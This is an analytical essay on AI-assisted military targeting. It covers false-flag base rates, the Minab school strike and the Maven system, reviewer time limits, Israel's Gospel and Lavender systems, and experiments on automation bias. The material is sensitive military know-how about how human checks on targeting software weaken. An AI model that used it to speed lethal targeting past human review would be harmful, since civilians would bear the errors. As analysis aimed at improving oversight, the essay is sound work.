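The colonel also needs to know what the number measures. If it is the chance that the vehicle is a launcher, it doesn't account for whether the enemy has abandoned the launcher or whether children are nearby. Some software ranks targets by military importance, in which case a 90 might mean "strike this one early" and have nothing to do with certainty.

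### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose drones track 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, the only lawful targets. The software flags 90% of the launchers and, by mistake, 5% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. An officer who hears that the system "catches 90% of launchers" and concludes that a flagged vehicle is 90% likely to be a launcher overestimates the chance by a factor of about six.

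Before the software assesses a vehicle, the odds that it is a lawful target are 1 to 99. The software flags 90% of lawful targets and 5% of other vehicles, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18. They become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. The flag makes it more likely that the vehicle is a lawful target, but the probability is still low because lawful targets are only 1 in 100 of the vehicles.

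Test results can hide how few of the software's flags are right. The same software gives the right answer for 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles, so a salesman can truthfully call it 95% accurate. Software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the same vehicles. If testers used equal numbers of launchers and lorries, which is convenient for a trial, they could honestly report that about 95% of the flags were right, even though only 15% would be right in the field.

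Fewer false alarms help a great deal. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the other vehicles and still caught 90% of the targets, about 65% of its flags would be right, which still leaves roughly one in three wrong. But a stricter threshold for flagging usually makes the software miss more real targets, so developers need a better model or a better sensor to reduce false alarms without that loss.

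The share of targets among the tracked vehicles, or base rate, depends on where the force is looking. If good intelligence sends the drones to a road where half the traffic belongs to a missile brigade, nearly all the flags will be right. When the brigade leaves, most of them will be wrong, even though the software hasn't changed. Staff can estimate the current share of correct flags by picking 50 at random and having analysts examine each one thoroughly. If about eight are lawful targets, the commander knows that roughly one flag in six is right that week.

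Searches through very large collections have the same problem. Clearview AI, which has offered Ukraine its facial recognition system, claims to hold 10 billion images. Wood and colleagues say the system's overall reliability is unclear. If a search wrongly matched one image in a million, a single photograph would produce 10,000 false matches. A real system would show only the closest matches, but even the closest can be the wrong person.

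### When a second check adds something

If the force acts only when a second, independent check of equal quality agrees with the first, the share of correct flags rises from 15% to about 77% at the original error rates. The second check again flags 81 of the 90 correctly identified targets, but only about 25 of the 495 mistakes. The force now misses 19 of the 100 targets instead of 10.

Independence here means that the second check is no more likely to misidentify a lorry that the first check misidentified than any other lorry. This is hard to achieve because two analysts who study the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake, as do two models trained on the same labelled examples. If the second check reuses the first one's source, for example by looking up the same database entry again, it approves all 585 vehicles and adds nothing. If it copies the first answer half the time and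 is independent otherwise, it brings the share only to about 25%.

| Arrangement | Vehicles flagged | Lawful targets among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 5% false alarms | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| One check, 0.5% false alarms | about 140 | 90 | 65% |
| Two independent checks, 5% false alarms each | about 106 | 81 | 77% |
| Two checks, the second copying half the time | about 345 | about 86 | 25% |
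| Two checks that use the same source | 585 | 90 | 15% |

These figures are invented, and a real force would rarely know its own so exactly. But the colonel can ask where each confirmation came from. If a map marker, a written summary and an analyst's note all go back to one intercepted call, they count as one piece of evidence. A radar image or a fresh photograph is stronger evidence than these repeats, and so is the judgment of an analyst who writes down what the vehicle is before seeing the machine's label, which takes almost no effort to arrange.

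### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the dead at 168, and there is no final count, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

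The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the school had operated since 2016 behind a wall that separated it from the compound, with murals, signs and playgrounds that identified it as a place for young children. Commercial satellite images reviewed by the Los Angeles Times show that builders had apparently finished the separating walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Even if the pupils were children of the Guard's naval staff, as a journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* said, they were civilians.

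The evidence that American forces hit the school is strong, although the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Within days, US military investigators thought it likely but had not reached a final conclusion, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Officials involved in the later Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that two American Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible.

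The UN experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit it directly, along with 12 other structures in the compound next door. These findings suggest that the school was not hit by a stray missile and that somebody had put it on a list of military targets.

The UN mission blames the United States for failing to update its targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. It considers the attack indiscriminate and therefore a war crime because, in its view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission is not a court, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, but in their published replies they mostly attacked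 the UN Human Rights Council and didn't address the evidence about the building.

Unnamed officials gave the Los Angeles Times the most detailed account of the error. They said the site was still classified as a Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Early press reports likewise said Central Command officers had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates. One intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

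The officials said the school went through the usual stages of target review, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. None of these accounts names the people who reviewed it or describes what they looked at. The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review it. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and commanders had also decided not to involve the group in planning. Their review was customary but not mandatory, and it might not have caught the error.

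The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as designed but staff wrongly assumed that it checked for such problems. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

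The claim about over-reliance on AI has less support than it seems to. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats it, but attributes it to a Bloomberg investigation and shares some sentences with the Los Angeles Times article. The two articles seem to have the same origin, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The claim that staff ran the school through Maven and trusted the software too much is therefore a credible allegation by insiders about an unpublished inquiry. There is no public evidence that an AI model identified the school as a military site, and a human-made record already listed it as one. It is not known whether Maven's software moved the school up the list.

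Even without any AI, the case shows that repeated review achieves little when everyone uses the same record. If each reviewer only confirmed that the coordinates matched the database entry, ten reviewers would have been no better than one. A recent satellite picture, of the kind on sale to the public, would have been an independent check.

### Whether explanations help

Many developers try to help the reviewer by having the software explain its result. The explanation may be a coloured patch over the part of the picture that most influenced the label, a list of factors, or a paragraph of text.

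In laboratory studies, an AI's explanations often persuade people without making their decisions more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

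*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. The size of the payment for a correct answer also affected how much people relied on wrong advice.

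The two results are consistent if explanations help mainly by making an assessment easier to check. Anyone can follow a marked route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. A coloured patch over the back of a lorry shows which pixels influenced the model's output, but the colonel still can't tell whether the long object there is a missile or a pipe. Neither study involved officers or weapons, so applying the results to targeting is an inference. They do suggest that the screen should show details that help a reviewer check the assessment. In Minab, the explanation "listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility" would have been accurate but useless. Adding "last checked against imagery in 2015" (an invented date) would have given a reviewer a reason to look again.

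Explanations from a language model need particular care because the model can write convincing reasons for a label that other software produced, even if that software did not use those reasons. A link to the original picture is less impressive, but a commander can check it more easily.

### What a later investigator needs

An investigator has to reconstruct what the approving officer could have known, which requires the original sensor data, the database entry as it stood that day, the software's version and settings, and the exact display the officer saw, including any score or warning. The investigator also needs to know who else reviewed the target, which sources they used, how long they looked and whether anyone objected. A record of the final approval alone can't show whether the officer overlooked a warning or never received one.

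Old versions of a database matter because staff will correct it after a disaster. If they overwrite the entry, they destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. With the old data, investigators could also run Palantir's new checking functions on the Minab entry as it stood on 27 February and see whether they flag it. That would be a better test of the fix than the company's assurance.

Such records don't always exist. According to Hehir, who campaigns for stricter rules, when journalists and others asked the Pentagon about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. If she is right, nobody can work out how often the software contributed to errors in those strikes or prevented them. Keeping records takes storage and some effort, and much of the material would have to stay secret, but investigators with security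 clearance could still examine it.

Delay also harms an inquiry, because people forget what was on a screen. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the US military had put off an intelligence review related to Minab, although the main inquiry had interviewed service members involved in the strike. In October, according to the Straits Times, senior Pentagon officials intended to hold back the inquiry's report until at least after the November elections. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months, but the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon still calls it ongoing.

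## How the number of targets shortens human review

To check a target properly, an analyst may have to open the original picture, find out when anyone last looked at the site and wait for a fresh photograph. The time available for this depends on how many people share the work and how many targets they must get through:

minutes per nomination = (reviewers on duty × minutes available) ÷ nominations

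If 20 reviewers are on duty at all times and 1,000 target nominations arrive in a day, each nomination can have 28.8 minutes of one reviewer's time. If one officer must approve all 1,000, each can have about 86 seconds, even if the officer works all 24 hours.

These are upper limits, since reviewers also take breaks, brief their replacements and wait for pictures to load. Requiring two independent checks of every target halves the time for each check to 14.4 minutes.

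A target may also pass through both stages, with an analyst spending half an hour on it and the officer 86 seconds. The officer then has time to read the analyst's conclusion but not to test it. Hiring more analysts doesn't give the officer more time, because the officer still has 1,000 decisions to make. Letting more officers approve attacks gives each of them more time per target, but it usually moves the decision to a lower rank.

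Software can propose more targets than people can review. Suppose a proper review takes 30 minutes. With twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, 960 reviews can be finished in a day. If the software proposes 2,000 targets, 1,040 are left over, and some of them will have moved. The commander can find more reviewers, raise the score a target needs to be reviewed, accept the backlog or shorten the review. Trained reviewers are scarce in the middle of a war, and a backlog looks like missed chances. Shortening the review is tempting because any harm it does isn't visible that day.

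### Targets approved before the war

The number of targets struck on the first day of a planned campaign is a poor guide to how long each was reviewed, because staff may have spent years reviewing them beforehand. Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, kept such targets in a "target bank" for Gaza and Lebanon. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it, according to Dwoskin's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024), an investigation for The Washington Post.

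Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets in the example come from such a bank, and each needs only a five-minute check that nothing has changed. Those checks take 4,000 of the day's 28,800 reviewer-minutes, which leaves 124 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. A force could therefore strike 1,000 targets in a day without rushing its reviewers. But five minutes is enough only if the old file is sound, and in Minab the file was out of date because the building was no longer in military use.

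The simple calculation becomes more accurate as a war goes on, because the force strikes the targets it has prepared, the enemy moves, and staff have to find and review new targets within days or hours. According to the Washington Post's sources, the Israeli army's target bank in Gaza ran low, and the army turned to AI to refill it without slowing the bombing. The pace of strikes in the third week of a war is therefore better evidence of hurried review than the pace on the first day.

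### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The Maven Smart System speeds up the search for targets and the paperwork that follows. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank that had access to unpublished Palantir documents. Computer-vision software puts a yellow box around a possible target in a video feed. The user can select it, compare the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, order the attack and watch the result. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

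The best-known measure of how much Maven reduces the staff needed for targeting comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, in a targeting cell reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

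Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. She leaves out details of how the system works because it is in use, and her comparison doesn't include error rates. The general who championed the project judged its progress by targeting efficiency. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Maven saves labour, but little evidence about mistakes. She also compares an exercise that used practice targets with a war in which the enemy was hiding.

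During the exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Scarlet Dragon ran on a 90-day cycle of development and testing, which left time for such repairs. A reviewer with 86 seconds might notice the same fault but could do little more than reject the target.

Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions in an hour. If the 20-person cell had to make them all, each decision would get 1.2 minutes of one person's time. But Probasco describes this as a goal for "firing units" and doesn't say how many people would share the work. She also says that the 1,000 include decisions to dismiss a target. That is sensible, because counting only strikes would give staff no credit for the work of rejecting targets.

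Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* notes that Central Command claimed US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. CSIS says Maven helped and that the total was ten times what was possible before it, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure.

The review time per target cannot be calculated from the 1,000 alone, so the formula's results of 28.8 minutes and 1.4 minutes are not reliable estimates. The number of reviewers is not public, and neither is the number of nominations, which must have been higher than the number of strikes if reviewers rejected any. Staff had also probably prepared many of the targets in advance, since this was the opening day of a campaign. Review may have been hurried at this pace, but the pace alone doesn't prove that it was.

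### Gospel and Lavender

More is publicly known about Israel's review of targets in Gaza, mainly because people who did the work have talked to journalists. The two systems that nominated targets there were Gospel, which marks buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which marks people.

Gospel's algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, also describes a system that can generate targets "almost automatically", far faster than before. The investigation drew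 on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community.

The army said it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war, or about 540 a day. By mid-December 2023 the total had passed 22,000, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), a report from the American public broadcaster OPB. That is an average of more than 300 a day for nearly ten weeks.

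Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the system probably learns from a list of people the army already suspects and then identifies others who resemble them. Being in a chat group with a suspect or changing phones often could raise a person's score. Officers reportedly set the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

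This threshold affects how long the queue is and how many errors it contains. Suppose a strict threshold marks 10,000 people, 5% of them wrongly, and a looser one marks 30,000, 15% of them wrongly. With the looser threshold, the same reviewers have a third of the time for each person and nine times as many mistakes to find (4,500 instead of 500). These numbers are invented, but lowering a threshold generally adds the most doubtful cases.

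The claim that officers approved targets in seconds comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew it made errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to everyone marked, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

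Such a check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it couldn't catch the kind of error the officers described, in which Lavender marked a man who had only a loose connection to Hamas or none.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the account. In a statement to the Guardian, they called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said they use no AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Their directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and their procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

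The first part of the denial is hard to accept. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The second part may well be true, but a directive shows only what analysts were supposed to do. The IDF could check its records to see whether they followed it, but the statement gives no review times or rejection rates.

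The Washington Post published its investigation almost nine months after Abraham's, drawing on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. It reports that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Confirming a Lavender prediction had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence, but two people said the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

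Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The Post's figures contradict the idea that every review took only seconds. But the same article supports Abraham's source on the most important point, that for some targets reviewers checked only the person's sex. The two accounts may also describe different stages of review, since an analyst could spend an hour on a file that an officer then approved in 20 seconds.

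Kahn and colleagues are probably right that the commanders' standards mattered more than time pressure. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre early in the war, according to the Post. If a third of them were on duty at any time and all reviewed targets, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 people in about eight days. At 20 seconds per person, they would have finished in about two hours. Half-hour reviews would really have taken longer than eight days, because many of the soldiers had other work, including Gospel's targets. Even so, a lack of staff doesn't seem to explain reviews as short as 20 seconds. Someone had either decided that these targets needed little checking or allowed the short reviews to happen.

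None of these sources could see the whole process. An intelligence officer knows what happened at one desk or in one unit, and may have reasons to blame superiors. Former commanders know the rules but may not know how closely a night shift followed them. Human Rights Watch had no access to the systems and says it could not document when and where the army used them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. Readers can be fairly confident that the army relaxed its checks early in the war, because sources in two separate investigations say so, but it remains unknown how often an approval took only seconds.

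### Does speed rush reviewers or free their time?

Human Rights Watch argues that people under pressure to produce many targets quickly tend to rely too much on software that can supply them. Kahn and colleagues also warn that officers who need to decide faster may hand decisions to systems they know are imperfect. The opposing argument is that software takes over routine work and leaves people more time for hard cases. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes users spending more time on questions such as compliance with the law while machines handle technical detail, but she says this is how it works "in a perfect world" and also warns about over-reliance.

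The software does save time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% gathering it. Suppose that a target once took 100 minutes of work, three of them analysis, and that software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to seven. If staff still handled one target every 100 minutes, they could analyse each for 93 minutes. Or they could process ten times as many targets and give each the same three minutes of analysis. In this example, the tenfold increase that CSIS reports for Iran would use up all the time saved.

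The 18th Airborne comparison implies even less time for thought. Producing the same output with 20 people instead of 2,000 leaves one minute of staff time where there used to be 100, less than the three minutes Cukor's estimate allows for analysis alone. His figure was rough, and many of the 2,000 may have had other jobs, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, a unit that cuts its staff by 99% can't also give people much longer to consider each target unless it handles targets more slowly.

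To give hard cases more time, someone also has to identify them. With 20 reviewers and 1,000 nominations, spending ten minutes on each of 900 easy targets would leave over three hours for each of the other 100. That would be a good use of the software, but if staff sort the targets by its confidence score, its most confident mistakes will get only ten minutes of review. A better method would also send a target for long review when its file is old, its sources disagree or civilians live nearby, regardless of its score.

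The evidence from Gaza mostly supports the critics. Besides the relaxed rule on confirmation, the Post describes a unit that had to estimate how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings. Its analysts divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people thought to live in the area. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead. A soldier in the unit said that without AI the army might have phoned residents to see if they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

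A source told +972 Magazine that the Israeli army sometimes bombed based on a rough phone location to save the work of getting a better one. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who thinks Western armies must adopt AI, told the Post that the technology was a "game-changer" for pace but not, in his view, for quality.

Most of these examples, however, show commanders lowering the standard, which is a different problem from reviewers checking less carefully because the queue is long. More reviewers or a shorter queue would help tired analysts but would not prevent an order to accept one source instead of two. Only a higher authority or a binding rule could do that. Pressure from superiors can also make a reviewer hurry even when the queue is short.

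The supporters' best evidence is the range of review times that the Post reports, from three minutes to five hours. Analysts would produce such a range if they dealt quickly with easy targets and spent longer on hard ones, but also if they were careful on quiet days and hasty on busy ones.

### Data that could settle the question

The two claims predict different things when the number of nominations per reviewer rises.

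| Measure | If volume rushes reviewers | If software frees their time |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Falls for easy and hard targets | Falls for easy targets, rises for hard ones |
| Share of nominations rejected | Falls on busy days | Stays about the same |
| Errors found later | Rise with the workload | Stay level or fall |

No single measure is enough to judge the quality of human review. Reviewers may reject fewer nominations because they are tired or because the software has improved. The number of errors found later depends on how hard anyone looks for them, so a force that never checks will report very few.

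A more reliable test is to plant incorrect nominations in the queue without telling the reviewers. Before any order reaches a weapon, testers remove the planted nominations that reviewers approved. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors on a quiet day and 25 of 50 on a busy one, the busy day's workload is too high. Staff could run this test in an exercise first, where failing to remove a planted target would do no harm.

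Hardly any of this information is public. For Gaza, anonymous sources have given a range of review times, one officer's estimate of 20 seconds, and an error rate of about 10%. For Iran, there is a claimed number of targets struck. Neither the United States nor Israel appears to have published rejection rates, or review times and errors by workload.

The armed forces probably have much of the data already. Maven carries a request from the analyst to the officer who decides, so it could easily record when each opened the file and what they did with it. The case for secrecy is fair for current figures, since an enemy who knew how many targets a headquarters could review in an hour might flood it with decoys. It is much weaker for old figures and for exercises. The Army could publish how many targets the 18th Airborne's 20-person cell dismissed in Scarlet Dragon, and how many of its choices were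 wrong, without revealing much about current operations.

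## When people trust automated advice too much or too little

A reviewer with a clear picture and plenty of time can still approve a wrong target because the software has been right all week, or dismiss a correct warning because the software made a silly mistake yesterday. Psychologists have studied these tendencies, called automation bias and algorithm aversion, for decades in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms. Fewer experiments have used military tasks, and most of those with soldiers are recent.

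### How reliable software weakens checking

Automation bias often begins with sensible behaviour. An analyst who is new to a system checks everything. After the system has made several hundred correct identifications, checking starts to seem like a waste of time, so the analyst opens fewer source pictures and spends less time on each. Kahn and colleagues describe severe cases in which people follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it.

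Less checking can cancel out the benefit of better software. Suppose software makes 1,000 identifications, 100 of them wrong, and an analyst who knows it is unreliable checks 90% of the identifications. If checking a wrong identification always catches the error, ten errors reach the approving officer. A new version makes only ten errors in 1,000, but the analyst now rarely finds any and checks only 20% of the identifications, so eight errors reach the officer. If the analyst stops checking altogether, all ten do, as many as with the old version.

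The numbers in this example are invented. The analyst has saved a great deal of time, and checking less is reasonable when errors are rarer. But a single targeting error can kill a family, and checking less becomes automation bias when the analyst cuts back further than the remaining errors justify.

Experiments suggest that people check automation less when it is reliable. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera (2016) reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers did several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied.

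Kahn and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparisons also suggest that consistent performance matters, because people stop checking a system when they have had no recent reason to check it. Targeting software might work well for weeks in one district, so that its users get out of the habit of checking it, and then fail when the force moves to another.

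Automation can also lead people to miss things. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found that people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid, partly because they missed events that the aid failed to flag. A related article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes two problems in targeting. A commander may see several plausible targets and give too much weight to the one the system recommends. But the software may also have narrowed the choice before the commander looks, and being more sceptical of the recommendation won't undo that.

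Algorithm aversion often starts with a visible mistake. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. They trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Those who got the explanation relied on the detector more, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

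Calibrated trust sometimes means leaving the machine alone because that is the safest choice. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot. However, few targeting systems have a record nearly as good as that computer's.

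### The aircraft task in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

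After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers told participants that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

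Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. They think beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and the best informed rely on it about as much as they should.

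The curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who corrected a mistake counts the same as someone who was talked out of the right answer, so the fall from 25% to 16% could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased, which supports the better judgement explanation.

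The top of the curve is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both questions about AI correctly. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five on a task with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, so many participants had little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's.

Participants' confidence in their own ability affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Participants who generally had little trust in AI paid less attention to how well tested the system was, while those with more trust were substantially more likely to follow a well-tested system.

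### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, which trains many future US Army officers. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25.

To measure errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

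| Result in easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as the paper counts it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted probability of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two pairs of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The cadets' 3.9% is 20 errors in 516 rounds, but the advice was right in about half of those rounds, so this error was impossible in them. The 8.3% comes from a statistical model that includes only the 870 rounds with wrong advice across both groups and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had wrong advice, their error rate was 20 in 258, or 7.8%, and the same calculation for the public gives 18.0%. Both are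 close to the adjusted figures, so the adjustments made little difference. The adjusted pair is the better estimate of how often a wrong label will mislead people.

Even those figures may be too low for that purpose, because a participant who had already made the same mistake as the adviser could not be led into it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers were right about as often in the rounds with wrong advice, that advice changed about 10% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. It also makes the public look more foolish than they were, because people who are nearly guessing lose little by taking advice.

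The figures for rejecting correct advice should be read with more caution. Kahn and colleagues treat these rejections as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But they count people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly" and kept that answer after learning that the software agreed could therefore count as rejecting correct advice.

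The totals suggest that the paper counts rounds in which the cadet and the software already agreed. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds with AI advice would be expected. The paper counts 516, far too many if it had left out the rounds that began in agreement. Most of the 229 "rejections" were therefore probably agreements. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The study is decent evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but it provides little evidence of how often either group turned down good advice.

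### Trusting the test label

The paper reports that cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing. They switched about as often with a machine adviser (6.5%) as with a human one (6.1%). Among the matched public, neither difference was statistically significant.

An army would want its officers to care more about testing than about whether advice comes from a machine. In this experiment, however, advice from an adviser described as "tested" was as likely to be wrong as advice from an untested one. The cadets behaved sensibly given what they had been told, but they had no way to check it. In a headquarters, describing a system as "extensively tested" could encourage automation bias if nobody knew the test conditions.

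The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to expect benefits from it. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while clearly more of the public agreed than disagreed.

### What the cadet study leaves out

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. The researchers compared cadets with a public sample, rather than trained cadets with untrained ones, and the two groups differ in many ways. West Point selects its students, and all the cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The model adjusts for sex and age but not for nationality or academic selection. Horowitz himself told Defense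 One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots came into common use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of participants' first answers, but experience with chatbots could well affect how they respond to advice from an AI. The cadets also volunteered, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the marks in a course, so they may have been more diligent or more interested in the subject than other cadets.

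The survey also left out several things that make targeting difficult. It could not measure missed alerts, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Their mistakes could not kill anyone, and no senior officer was waiting for their answers. The adviser's apparent rank might also matter, since *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports such an effect in a simulation with 32 civilian volunteers.

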